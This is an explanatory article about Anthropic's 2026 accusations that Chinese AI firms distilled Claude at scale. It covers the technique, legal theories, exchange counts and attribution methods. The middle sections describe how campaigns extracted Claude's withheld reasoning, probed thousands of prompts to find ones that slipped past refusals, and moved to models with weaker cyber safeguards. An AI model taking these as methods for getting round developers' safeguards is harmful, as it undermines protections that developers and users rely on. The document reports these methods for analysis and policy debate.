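# Anthropic's reports of industrial-scale distillation of Claude and the countermeasures it proposed

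## What distillation is and when it is called illicit

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own products. It became a subject of dispute between American and Chinese companies in early 2025, when OpenAI complained that others were distilling its models. The dispute widened in 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused several Chinese AI companies of secretly collecting Claude's answers on a very large scale and training competing models on them. Anthropic calls this "illicit distillation". Much of the argument is about the word "illicit", because distillation is a common technique and US law does not forbid it as such.

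### From a teacher's answer to a student's training

*The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) traces the technique to Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who showed that a single small model could come close to the accuracy of much larger systems. In the traditional form, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible output (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). Paying customers of Claude normally receive only text, so the distillation now in dispute uses text.

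The developer first chooses tasks in an area where the student is weak. It sends them to the teacher through an API, which lets software send requests to a model on the owner's servers, and saves the answers. Then it discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) used this method with two openly available teachers. Each teacher produced about 283,000 correct worked solutions, and two other models shortened these to between 8.6 and 21 percent of their original length before the students trained on them.

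In an invented example, a developer has a Python function that should return the median of a list but gives the wrong result whenever the list has an even number of entries. The developer asks the teacher to fix it. The teacher returns a corrected version and an explanation that the original picks one middle entry where it should average two. The developer runs the corrected version on test lists such as 1, 2, 3, 4, for which it must return 2.5. If the code passes, the request and reply together become one training record; otherwise, the developer discards the reply.

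Supervised fine-tuning is the step in which the student learns to imitate such records. For each one, the student assigns a probability to every successive token (a word or part of a word) of the teacher's reply, given the request and the tokens that came before. Training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to reduce the sum

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

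where x is the request and yₜ is the t-th token of the reply. The sum is small when the student gives the teacher's wording a high probability. After many thousands of records, the student can often repair bugs that appeared in none of them.

Anthropic describes two further uses of a teacher, both in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests in which Claude graded answers against a rubric, a list of marking criteria, to provide the scores for another model's training. A test program could score attempts at the median function, but other work is much harder to mark. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of translating an entire codebase into another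 programming language while keeping every feature working. The other use is to have Claude write tens of thousands of tasks, which the student then attempts by itself.

It is unclear how much a borrowed grader helps. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that graders in reinforcement learning are too messy to give a big lift, and that distillation helps mainly in supervised fine-tuning and the training stage just before it. Distillation can still complement reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems and found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone. Distillation widened the range of problems that a student model could solve at least once in many tries, and reinforcement learning then made it solve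 them more reliably. The student models had at most 3 billion parameters (weights), far fewer than a leading commercial model.

### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Current models usually work through a hard problem step by step before they answer, and the record of these steps is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Along with the final answer, a trace gives the student model the intermediate steps to copy, including how to split up the problem, what to check, and when to abandon an approach. These steps carry over to new problems far better than the answer does.

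Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, measured the difference using answers from an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna. A small student model trained on both reasoning steps and final responses scored 8.93 percentage points higher on grade-school mathematics, and 6.40 points higher on competition problems, than one trained on final responses alone. The steps were approximations of GPT-5.6-Luna's hidden reasoning, and each score comes from a single run, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its exact size.

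Developers of closed models therefore tend to show only a summary of the trace, or nothing. This makes it harder for users to follow and check an answer. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes having a small auxiliary model rewrite each trace so that people can still use it but student models learn less from it. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 46.88 on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, after training on rewritten traces, compared with 54.17 after training on the originals. Summaries protect less than developers hoped. In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, a student trained on summaries and then with reinforcement learning gained about as much as one trained on full traces.

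### What the word "illicit" rests on

A distiller trains a different model on the teacher's answers, and that model approximates the teacher in the areas the answers cover. This differs from stealing the weights, which gives the thief the teacher itself, ready to run. As CNAS points out, securing the weights is no defence against distillation, because the distiller never needs access to them and collects the answers through the same interface that serves paying customers.

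Distillation also has many uses that nobody objects to. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate" and notes that leading developers distil their own models into cheaper ones. OpenAI sells tools for distillation, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used distillation techniques for its open model Olmo 3. Distillation between competitors is less clearly accepted. Sokhansanj quotes Elon Musk acknowledging in court that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

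Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them in another model without authorisation. Under this definition, an American start-up that openly trained a small rival model on Claude's answers would break its contract but would hardly count as an illicit distiller. CNAS prefers the term "adversarial distillation" and limits it to unauthorised access for the benefit of a foreign adversary.

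Anthropic's complaint rests on three grounds, of which the contract is the clearest. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use Claude to train competing AI models, to resell access without approval, or to help anyone else do either. But customers own the outputs, provided they comply with the rest of the terms. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows ordinary users to train a tool that sorts reviews by sentiment or summarises documents, but not a general-purpose chatbot. Anthropic gives two reasons for the restriction. It does not want its service used to build competitors, and it says a model trained on Claude's outputs will lack Claude's safeguards.

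Geography is another ground for calling distillation illicit. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. The ban therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The announcement cited distillation as one of the risks, alongside the power of authoritarian governments to compel companies to share data.

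The last ground for calling distillation illicit is deception. Companies that cannot open an account in their own name go through proxy services, also called transfer stations, which resell access and hide who is using it. According to Anthropic, these services open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. A single request in such a campaign can look harmless, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Anthropic infers a campaign when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

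### How far US law reaches

Neither US nor Chinese law contains a clear, actionable definition of distillation. A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin Global, a business news outlet, that this is why American companies have lobbied the government instead of suing. Any lawsuit would have to rely on older bodies of law, some of which fit distillation better than others.

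Breach of contract is the easiest claim to state, and Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract "the real battleground". But Anthropic's terms require arbitration, exclude lost profits, and cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which are small compared with the value of a competitive model. Anthropic could still seek an order to stop the conduct, and could argue that the cap does not cover deliberate fraud because it applies only as far as the law permits. Anthropic would first have to show who was behind the accounts. A company that bought saved exchanges with Claude from a reseller may never have accepted the terms.

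Copyright offers developers less protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that US courts have not recognised copyright in works without a human author. According to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that merely writing a prompt is generally not enough human contribution. Copyright may well protect Claude's software code, but distillation does not copy that code. *From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) finds infringement unlikely under existing law. Sokhansanj finds that patents offer no better protection, and the leading developers have not claimed that distillation infringes any.

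Trade-secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and an answer that any account holder can obtain is hard to describe that way. Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* sets out the opposing theory that the secret is the whole body of learned capability, which the owner releases only through controlled access. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed over mass scraping of insurance quotes from a public website, though that dispute also involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. Sokhansanj considered a successful claim very unlikely, but wrote in July 2026 that the case "would be different" if distillers obtained full non-public reasoning, of which there was then no evidence. Two months later, Anthropic reported that several companies had extracted hidden reasoning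 traces from Claude. If Anthropic can prove this, the strongest objection to a trade-secret claim, that any account holder can obtain the information, would be much weaker.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to cover people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but not people who misuse information they may lawfully see. An ordinary breach of terms therefore falls outside the act. Someone who returns under a false identity after a ban has a weaker defense. Sokhansanj points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of defendants who used other people's credentials to get past the login of a public state website. CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud. It also cites a civil suit that Microsoft filed in December 2024 against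 a service reselling stolen access to OpenAI models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which suggests a judgment would be hard to enforce. Congress is considering a bill aimed at distillation itself.

### The charge of double standards

Many commentators derided Anthropic's first accusations because Anthropic had trained Claude on other people's work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that in September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries. Sokhansanj argues more broadly that leading developers have drawn on published research, open-source software and humanity's shared writing, and now want to stop others from learning from them.

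The usual reply separates the technique from the conduct around it. Maldonado argues in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that the wrong is in the fraudulent accounts and deliberate evasion of access controls, and that terms of service, as private contracts, are a poor basis for federal sanctions. This answers part of the charge, because the victim's past misconduct does not make false identities and stolen cards acceptable. But the authors also complained about how Anthropic obtained the material, so the two cases are more alike than the reply suggests. Where there is no fraud and Anthropic relies only on its rule against competing models, the reply leaves most of the charge of double standards unanswered.

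### Export controls and the three disclosures

The US government's interest in distillation comes largely from its chip export controls, which restrict the supply of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Training and running powerful models takes enormous computing power, and the controls aim to keep that power scarce for Chinese developers. A company that distils Claude benefits from computing that Anthropic has already paid for, without importing the chips used for it. The export rules do not prevent this. According to CNAS, as of June 2026 the Commerce Department did not treat API access to a model as an item under its control. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines the controls but also strengthens the case for them, since large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

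Anthropic made its accusations in three stages:

- **23 February 2026.** In a blog post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and called for coordinated action by AI developers, cloud providers and policymakers.
- **June 2026.** In a letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the technology group that develops the Qwen models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.
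- **September 2026.** In a wider report on misuse of Claude, Anthropic described further activity by Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, and added Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime.

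## What Anthropic reported about campaigns against Claude

Anthropic measures a distillation campaign in exchanges, each one request to Claude and the reply. It disclosed totals of more than 16 million exchanges in February, 28.8 million in June and about 190 million in September. The figures come from Anthropic's analysis of its own traffic records, which it has not published.

### February and June

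In February, Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, mostly to capture Claude's skill at agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software by itself. Moonshot AI made over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek made over 150,000. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers, and in others it asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these replies to teach its own models to avoid censored topics.

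Anthropic saw most of the MiniMax campaign because it detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The operators were evidently watching Claude's releases and could change models quickly. The switch alone is weak evidence of distillation, since a software firm that depends on Claude may also change versions on release day. Anthropic relied more on technical traces of who sent the requests, and on timing that matched MiniMax's public product plans.

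Anthropic made the June accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee. It wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Reuters saw the letter, and AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) carried the Reuters report.

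The letter also warned that distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic does not offer to the general public. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) quotes the letter's complaint that such campaigns turn American research spending into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". In September, Anthropic reported no attempts to distil Mythos, so the warning concerns what Chinese developers can learn from Claude models that are publicly available.

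### September

In its September report, Anthropic named seven companies, and Alibaba's campaign was by far the largest. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The campaign mainly targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, two of Anthropic's larger commercial models. According to Anthropic, Alibaba turned the results into supervised fine-tuning data and used it in three versions of Qwen. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second.

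Anthropic reports that Alibaba induced Claude to write out its reasoning as part of the visible answer, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek got around a control in the API to recover reasoning that Anthropic withholds from customers. Another company, which Anthropic does not name, tested more than twelve thousand requests to find which would expose the reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company built a larger campaign on those that worked.

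Xiaomi saved its users' conversations with its MiMo models and ran them through Claude to produce better training examples. Most of this traffic began just as a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending, and Anthropic says Xiaomi "may have" offered the trial to collect developers' sessions. The timing fits, but companies often launch products with free trials.

As part of its campaign, Zhipu tried to collect answers on cybersecurity before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. Its researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberate flaw to retrieve hidden text. They first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, which has stronger safeguards on cyber requests, but gave up on it because the safeguards spoiled the results. They then used another US developer's leading model to solve the challenges,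 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers.

Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these two models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker, but it does not explain how it learned their reasons. This account reflects well on Fable, but it also means that Fable's safeguards only diverted the campaign, part of which moved to another Anthropic model.

### Comparing the counts

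The table lists the figures from all three disclosures. A dash marks a figure missing from the published accounts. The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot in September are calculated over an assumed three full months.

| Disclosure | Company | Period (2026) | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | – | over 150,000 | – | about 24,000 for all three companies | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
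| February | Moonshot AI | – | over 3.4 million | – | hundreds, within the 24,000 | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| February | MiniMax | – | over 13 million | – | within the 24,000 | Agentic coding, tool use |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April–5 June | over 28.8 million | 640,000 | almost 25,000 | – |
| September | Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | 1.6 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
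| September | Moonshot AI | May–July | over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day window | Reasoning traces, answers for its own customers |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | – | Reasoning traces, answers for its own customers |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day window | Reasoning traces, grading, cybersecurity |
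| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 | more than 1,500 | Improved versions of its users' sessions |
| September | SenseTime | – | – | – | – | Saved exchanges bought from vendors |
| September | MiniMax | – | – | – | – | Exchanges passing through its own proxy service |

The five September counts add up to about 190 million requests, four-fifths of them from Alibaba. The counts cover periods ranging from 14 days to three months, so the ranking changes when the campaigns are compared by daily average. DeepSeek is third by total, but its daily average was more than three times Moonshot's.

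Adding the June and September counts for Alibaba would count some exchanges twice, because 36 of the 45 days in the letter fall within the later period. If the June count was complete, no more than 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place before 6 June, and at least 122 million took place in the following eight weeks. That would be about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the rate in the letter. Either Alibaba greatly increased its use of Claude after the letter, or Anthropic later found traffic that it had missed. Anthropic does not say which, and the numbers of accounts do not settle the question because in September it gave a size for only one of the two pools.

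DeepSeek's count rose about eightyfold from February, but this comparison is also uncertain. Anthropic gave no dates for the February campaigns, and some of the increase may reflect improvements it made to its detection systems during the year.

### Customers whose requests went to Claude

In September, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly used Claude to serve their own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 Kimi requests to Claude in one ten-day period and returned Claude's answers under Kimi's name. It kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. DeepSeek, Anthropic said, identified customers using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and forwarded some of their requests to Claude Opus.

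Whatever these customers typed also went to an American company. Anthropic gives examples:

- A Kimi user, whom Anthropic assesses as probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.
- An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company exposed internal code and working passwords from several firms.
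- Through DeepSeek, Anthropic received credentials for a Russian government database and material from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau.

Anthropic considers the practice likely to breach privacy laws and the companies' own terms. It does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers, and it infers that DeepSeek probably did not. Xiaomi's users, by contrast, got their answers from Xiaomi's models, and Claude received the conversations later. Those conversations contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people writing in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic found no indication that they included data from people in the United States.

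The examples also show that Anthropic can examine requests closely enough to identify the employer and project of someone who never chose to use Claude. This exposure would be a serious breach for a Chinese company that picked a domestic model to keep its data in China, even if Moonshot or DeepSeek never trained on the data.

### The market in access to Claude

Most of the accused companies reached Claude through proxy services, which also have many ordinary customers. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, studied the trade for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. She found professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists using proxies that advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, some at a tenth of Anthropic's official price. Academics and engineers in China told WIRED for *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s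 Geolocation Restrictions* that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code, which explains the demand.

A proxy service receives a customer's request, sends it to Claude from an account that appears to be outside China, and returns the reply. Other businesses supply the accounts, foreign phone numbers and payment methods. Some provide false identity documents, and a few recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. Uren attributes the low prices partly to free sign-up credits collected in bulk and to subscriptions shared by several users. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* adds stolen credentials to the list.

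Proxy operators can also make money by saving the requests and replies that pass through their service and selling the logs to developers as training data. Anthropic says many proxies do this without their users' knowledge. SenseTime's training data included exchanges bought from vendors, who had obtained them from applications and routing services that people used to reach Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the service's purpose is to harvest exchanges. That is plausible, but reselling popular foreign models could also be profitable even without harvesting.

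Logs bought in this market are of uncertain quality because some proxies charge for a leading model and quietly use a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited such unofficial services, partly by comparing their behaviour with the genuine models', and found that some did not behave like the models they advertised. A developer who buys "Claude" logs may therefore be training on a weaker model's answers.

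The market for logs also makes Anthropic's counts harder to interpret. A log that was sold appears in Anthropic's records as an ordinary request from a proxy customer, which may be why Anthropic gives no count for SenseTime. One proxy network also ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests, so Anthropic has to separate the two before it can count the distillation traffic.

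### How Anthropic identifies a company

Anthropic attributes a set of accounts to a particular organisation in two steps. It first looks for signs that one operator runs seemingly separate accounts. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, apparently to spread the load and avoid detection.

Anthropic then tries to identify the operator by comparing network addresses, servers and metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. Metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Timing also supported the attribution to MiniMax. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own services. Anthropic has "high confidence" in its attributions.

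If the metadata is as Anthropic describes, it is strong evidence that employees of these companies used Claude, but weaker evidence of the size of each campaign, because proxy services share accounts among clients. Some of the accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic does not explain how it divided the traffic of shared accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the counts might change under a different method.

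Outsiders can check little of this. For a dating-app fraud in the same September report, Anthropic published internet domains and a network address that other companies could look for in their own records, but it published no such list for the distillation cases. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation that names five of the seven companies Anthropic identified, but not Xiaomi or SenseTime. The advisory is not fully independent of Anthropic's account, since Caixin Global describes OpenAI and Anthropic as strong supporters of the investigation behind it.

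Kimi has sometimes told users that it is Claude. A columnist for China-US Focus, a website on US-China relations, asked Claude about this, and Claude attributed it to a probable configuration error or the user's own prompt. A model might also pick up the name from training on Claude's answers, or the user might really have been talking to Claude, as Anthropic now alleges. The remark alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Systematic comparison of the kind used in *Real Money, Fake Models* would better test whether a service is passing requests to Claude, but only while it is doing so.

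### What a count of exchanges leaves out

Many exchanges never become training examples, and their length varies from a single line to a long coding session, so even an exact count would not show how much a company trained on. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June, but Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already extracted. Alibaba used Claude to help build its own systems for developing models, and Moonshot used it to answer customers. Anthropic does not break down any company's total by purpose.

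A larger number of exchanges also does not necessarily mean a larger benefit. Anthropic says that in its own experiments distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. If so, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February could have mattered more than their small share of the total suggests.

Anthropic's records show what people asked Claude to do, but training takes place on the other company's computers. Anthropic says Alibaba used material from Claude in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A count of requests is not enough to support that claim, and Anthropic has not published the other evidence it would need. Anthropic may have been able to see more of SenseTime's training, because SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs.

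### Replies from the companies and from China

The accused companies have said very little. *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, reported in July that the Chinese firms had not yet responded to the accusations. Alibaba did not answer requests from Reuters or the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, for comment on the June letter.

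Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told the Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and divert attention from its own misuse of data (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data sources and better algorithms, but he offered no evidence about Alibaba's accounts. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too.

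Chinese officials have mostly responded to the US government. On 24 April, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called White House accusations of industrial-scale theft groundless. In July, assistant foreign minister Liu Bin said at a conference in Shanghai that some countries' fuss over distillation was mistaken and counterproductive. When the White House accused Moonshot of building its flagship model with Anthropic's technology, China replied that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

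The commerce ministry gave the fullest official reply on 9 September, the day before Anthropic's report, in response to the US agencies' advisory. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The reported reply does not address false identities or stolen payment cards. Distilling an open-source model whose licence permits it is also a poor comparison for distilling a service that bars Chinese companies.

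The claim about customers' data reportedly led to an investigation in China. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the country's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, the regulator summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at those two. It did not focus on Alibaba's much larger campaign, which suggests that it was concerned about Chinese data reaching an American company rather than the copying of Claude. As of 22 September, the regulator had announced no penalty, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly.

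## Whether distillation narrows the US lead and weakens chip export controls

Anthropic argues that distillation undermines chip export controls but also strengthens the case for them, because distillation itself requires advanced chips. The argument starts from its February 2026 claim that Chinese developers' recent progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

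This argument is hard to test from outcomes alone, because Anthropic can attribute Chinese models' progress to distillation and any lag to the export controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, attributes the strength of Chinese models to talented researchers, smuggled chips and foreign data centres as well as distillation, without estimating how much each contributes. Anthropic thinks the US might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by blocking both distillation and access to the chips, compared with "at least several months" now, but it gives no figure for distillation alone.

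### Where distillation saves chips and where it needs them

Anthropic claims both that distillation undermines export controls and that the controls limit distillation. These claims can both be true, even though a worse chip shortage should make distillation more attractive if it is a way around the shortage. Distillation undermines the controls if extracted exchanges make a model more capable without its developer getting more chips. The controls limit distillation if extra exchanges improve a model more when its developer has more chips. The claims would conflict only if extracted exchanges were less useful to a developer with more chips.

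Which of these is true depends on the stage of training. Distillation replaces computing power when a developer would otherwise have to generate and check its own training examples. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, calls distillation a shortcut to more compute. He thinks getting access to a banned API is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

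In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the student model has to learn from its own attempts, which another company's model cannot make for it. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power at this stage. The student must also be a capable model to begin with, and building one takes chips too. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly told US senators in April that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

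Anthropic went too far in February when it said that "executing this extraction at scale" requires advanced chips. Claude produces its answers on chips that Anthropic itself uses, and collecting those answers takes little more than accounts and a network connection. In May, Anthropic said instead that developers need a minimum amount of computing power to distil effectively, but it did not say how much.

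### How much text the exchanges contain

For supervised fine-tuning, the minimum is probably low. The February campaigns came to about 16.55 million exchanges, or 17 to 83 billion tokens if each exchange contained 1,000 to 5,000. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its V3 model used 14.8 trillion tokens for pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a large, general collection of text. The exchanges would be 0.1 to 0.6 percent of that.

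According to the same technical report, pretraining takes about 180,000 Nvidia H800 chip-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, training a model like V3 once on all the February exchanges would take 3,000 to 15,000 chip-hours, or less than a day on a cluster of 750 chips.

However, this is a lot of text compared with a fine-tuning set. Olmo 3's set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought a set ten times larger would be reasonable. He also assumed longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is plausible for coding sessions. From this he estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot, enough to improve their models meaningfully. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

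By September, Anthropic's count had reached about 190 million exchanges. At 1,000 to 5,000 tokens each, that is 190 to 950 billion tokens, or as much as 6 percent of V3's pretraining data. However, the companies used many of the exchanges for purposes other than training. Lambert also notes that training on a strong teacher model's answers sometimes makes a student model worse, for reasons researchers struggle to predict.

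### What experiments show about the gain

Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, although the two together did best.

The combination probably works best because reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that a model already produces now and then. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. The developer must pay for about 1,000 attempts to get one success to learn from. If distillation first raises the rate to one in 50, the same computing power yields 20 times as many successes. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

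1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

where p is the chance of success in each attempt. Over 64 attempts, it rises from 6 percent to 73 percent in this invented example. Javaheri and colleagues observed an increase of this kind after distillation.

This supports Anthropic's claim that distillation both weakens export controls and depends on chips. Training on another model's answers lets a developer get more out of scarce chips, but the developer still needs chips to turn that head start into a reliable model. Because the student models were so small, it is unknown how much a leading model would gain.

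Anthropic also found in its own experiments that distillation from a leading model can help a student acquire dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. This is plausible, because general reasoning helps with almost any task. But Anthropic has not said which student models, tests or comparison it used. A student that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone might gain the same capabilities, and without a comparison to such a student, it is hard to tell how much of the danger comes from distillation.

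### Whether the student loses the safeguards

In February, Anthropic said that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the original. By September, it said without qualification that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. The safeguards are likely to be lost because a distiller keeps the useful answers and discards the refusals, so the student model is trained on few examples of declining dangerous requests.

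The figures in Anthropic's May paper show that some Chinese models have weak safeguards, whatever the cause. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, tried a common technique for bypassing safeguards on DeepSeek's R1-0528. The model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation as of 2025.

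A developer can train a distilled model to refuse dangerous requests, just as it would any other model. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to write politically safe replies, so it could evidently teach its models to avoid a subject when it wanted to. Weak safeguards on weapons or hacking therefore reflect the developer's priorities at least as much as the source of its training data. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards later.

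### The US agencies' advisory

In their joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategies. They inferred this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which are evidence of the companies' effort but don't establish how much they gained. The agencies wrote that distillation had significantly shortened development and cut its cost, but gave no measurement of either.

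The advisory's lists of source models also have a dating problem. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the 12 came out later:

| American models on the list | Release (2025) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March to May |
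| Claude Sonnet 4 | May |
| Grok 4 | July |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September |

None of these could have helped train the first versions of R1 or V3, and the August and September releases also fall outside the agencies' own period. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both models during 2025. In that case, the list does little to explain how DeepSeek came so close to the leading American companies in January 2025, which made many people doubt the export controls.

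The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek's technical report does limit the figure to the final training run and exclude earlier research. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so using it as a teacher is hardly evidence of illicit extraction.

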